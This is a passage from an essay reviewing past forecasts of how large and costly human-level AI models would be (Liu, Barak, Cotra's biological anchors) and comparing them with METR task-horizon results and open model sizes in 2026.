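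Liu calculated the cost of training when the sizes of the model and dataset are optimally balanced. Under the original constants, the excess loss falls with the training computation C as 1070 / C^0.154, so a hundred times more computation doubles the length for which a model can pass. Liu estimated that GPT-4 could pass for about 150 words. A paper is 27 times longer and would take two billion times as much computation. If GPT-4 cost 10 million dollars, this would cost 2 × 10¹⁶ dollars, or 200 years of the world's economic output. Liu concluded that the first human-level AI would not be a scaled-up GPT.

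Much of that enormous cost comes from the faulty constants. Besiroglu himself helped to correct them a few months after Liu's essay. With a slowdown factor of 10, the two versions of the formula give these requirements for a paper:

| Constants | Parameters | Training tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 × 10¹⁵ | 4 × 10¹⁸ | 7 × 10³⁴ |
| Corrected | 2 × 10¹⁵ | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 2 × 10³² |

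At Liu's prices, the corrected cost is about one year of world output. The correction roughly halves the size of the model but divides the amount of text by about 190, so most of the error in Liu's original estimate came from the amount of data. Liu also left out falling prices. If the price of computing halves every two and a half years, as Cotra assumed, the cost drops a thousandfold in 25 years. The corrected estimate still calls for 2 × 10¹⁶ tokens, over a thousand times as much text as Llama 3 was trained on, so Liu was probably right that developers would need something besides more text.

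### Barak's 10 to 100 trillion parameters

In *Injecting some numbers into the AGI debate* (2022), the computer scientist Boaz Barak guessed, without relying on any one formula, how large a system would have to be to work as an above-average employee in many jobs done by computer. Barak assumed for the sake of argument that scale alone would suffice, and concluded that 10 to 100 trillion parameters might well be enough, or nearly enough.

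Barak had several rough reasons for this. On BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks, scores rose roughly with the logarithm of model size, and solving the whole collection seemed to require at least ten times the half-trillion parameters of Google's PaLM. Work also requires more reliability than a test does. A model that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time completes twenty steps without a mistake only 36 per cent of the time. Barak also mentioned the usual figure of 100 trillion parameters for the brain, but saw no reason why a network should have the same ability per parameter as the brain.

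Barak was more worried about cost than about size. Since a larger model also needs more text, training costs should grow with the square of the size. Starting from 5 million dollars for GPT-3, a 10-trillion-parameter model would cost 50 billion dollars and a 100-trillion-parameter model would cost 5 trillion. Running the smaller one fast enough to replace a person might cost 100 to 1,000 dollars an hour, because it would have to produce a person's unspoken thoughts as well as their words. Memory was also a problem, because GPT-3 could read only about 1,500 words at a time, and with the standard design, reading 100 times as much would take 10,000 times the computation.

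### The forecasts in late 2026

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures how long a task takes a skilled person when a model can complete it half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR put this length at up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. It was about an hour in March 2025. These results do not settle whether the models meet Barak's target or Cotra's, because the tasks are mostly software and a 50% success rate would be low for an employee. But the results are far ahead of what a median date in the 2050s would have suggested.

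AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* traces the idea of a time horizon for AI back to Cotra's report, but METR's horizon measures something different from Cotra's. Cotra's is the amount of experience needed to judge a change during training, while METR's is the length of a job that the finished model can do. A model trained mostly on short examples may still be able to finish long jobs, as Cotra had pointed out, and much of the training of current models is still next-token prediction. METR's results therefore don't rule out the anchor with a horizon of seconds, although Scott Alexander treats them as doing so in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026).

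None of these size forecasts has been tested directly. The table compares them with the 2.8 trillion parameters reported for Kimi K3, the largest of the open models discussed here.

| Estimate | Parameters | Relative to Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra, central | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 110 times |
| Cotra, full range | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ | 4 to 36,000 times |
| Dewey, limit for one-second tasks | 2 × 10¹² to 2 × 10¹⁶ | 0.7 to 7,000 times |
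| Direct Approach, one paper, slowdown factor 10, unlimited text | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 110 times |
| Barak | 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ | 4 to 36 times |

The strongest models are closed, and their developers do not publish their sizes. Estimates for GPT-5.5 are disputed and range from about 1.5 to 10 trillion parameters. The best evidence about size therefore comes from open models, which are some months behind in ability. If that lag makes little difference, a system that can complete a day's skilled work in half its attempts needs a few trillion parameters, about a hundredth of Cotra's central figure. A fully human-level system might need many more.

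Cotra's estimate of speed looks too high as well. DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses 49 billion parameters for each token, or about 10¹¹ operations. At five tokens a second, close to the pace of human reading, it does 5 × 10¹¹ operations a second, one twenty-thousandth of Cotra's 10¹⁶. The model may need more computation than this because it may write many tokens of reasoning for each token of its answer. Even with 100 reasoning tokens per answer token, it would need only about one two-hundredth of Cotra's figure.

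Alexander blames the late dates on Cotra's underestimate of progress in training. Cotra expected better algorithms to make each unit of computation about 30 per cent more effective each year. Epoch AI estimates that the actual rate was 200 per cent. Cotra relied mainly on one study of the fall in computation needed to match a 2012 image-recognition network, then assumed slower progress than the study found. Cotra's report acknowledged that this part had the least research behind it. With more money and cheaper chips included, the effective computation for training grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold, which over five years is 140,000-fold instead of 600-fold.

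The anchors themselves look reasonable at the faster rate. Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ operations in 2020. Six years of growth at 10.7-fold a year would bring the largest runs to the equivalent of 5 × 10²⁹ operations with 2020 methods. They would then reach the short-horizon median in little more than a year and the medium-horizon median in about five. Alexander reports a similar result for Tom Davidson's 2023 revision of the model, whose median moves from 2043 to 2030 with Epoch AI's growth rates. Cotra had moved her median to 2040 by 2022.

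On this evidence, Yudkowsky was right that the forecast dates were too late, but the new method he expected to make the calculation irrelevant has not appeared. In 2024, developers began letting models reason at length before answering. Alexander considers this the only notable break since 2020, but too small to count as the method Yudkowsky expected.

Barak's worries about cost also turned out to be more about training methods than size. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's mixture-of-experts design needs about a thirty-third of the computation per token that a dense network of the same size would. Models can now process texts of a million tokens without having become thousands of times larger. METR's task length rose from one hour to 27 hours, while the largest open models grew only about threefold, from Kimi K2 to Kimi K3. METR's top results come from closed models, so the two trends may not be comparable,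 but they suggest that training and longer reasoning contributed more than size did.

Errors about size are hard to separate completely from errors about training. Cotra's estimate of 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters was for the methods of 2020, and Epoch AI's measure of algorithmic progress partly reflects smaller models now doing what larger ones used to. The success of a model with a few trillion parameters in 2026 therefore does not prove that one of the same size could have succeeded in 2020, but it does show that the brain's synapse count was a poor guide to how many parameters engineers would need once they had better methods.
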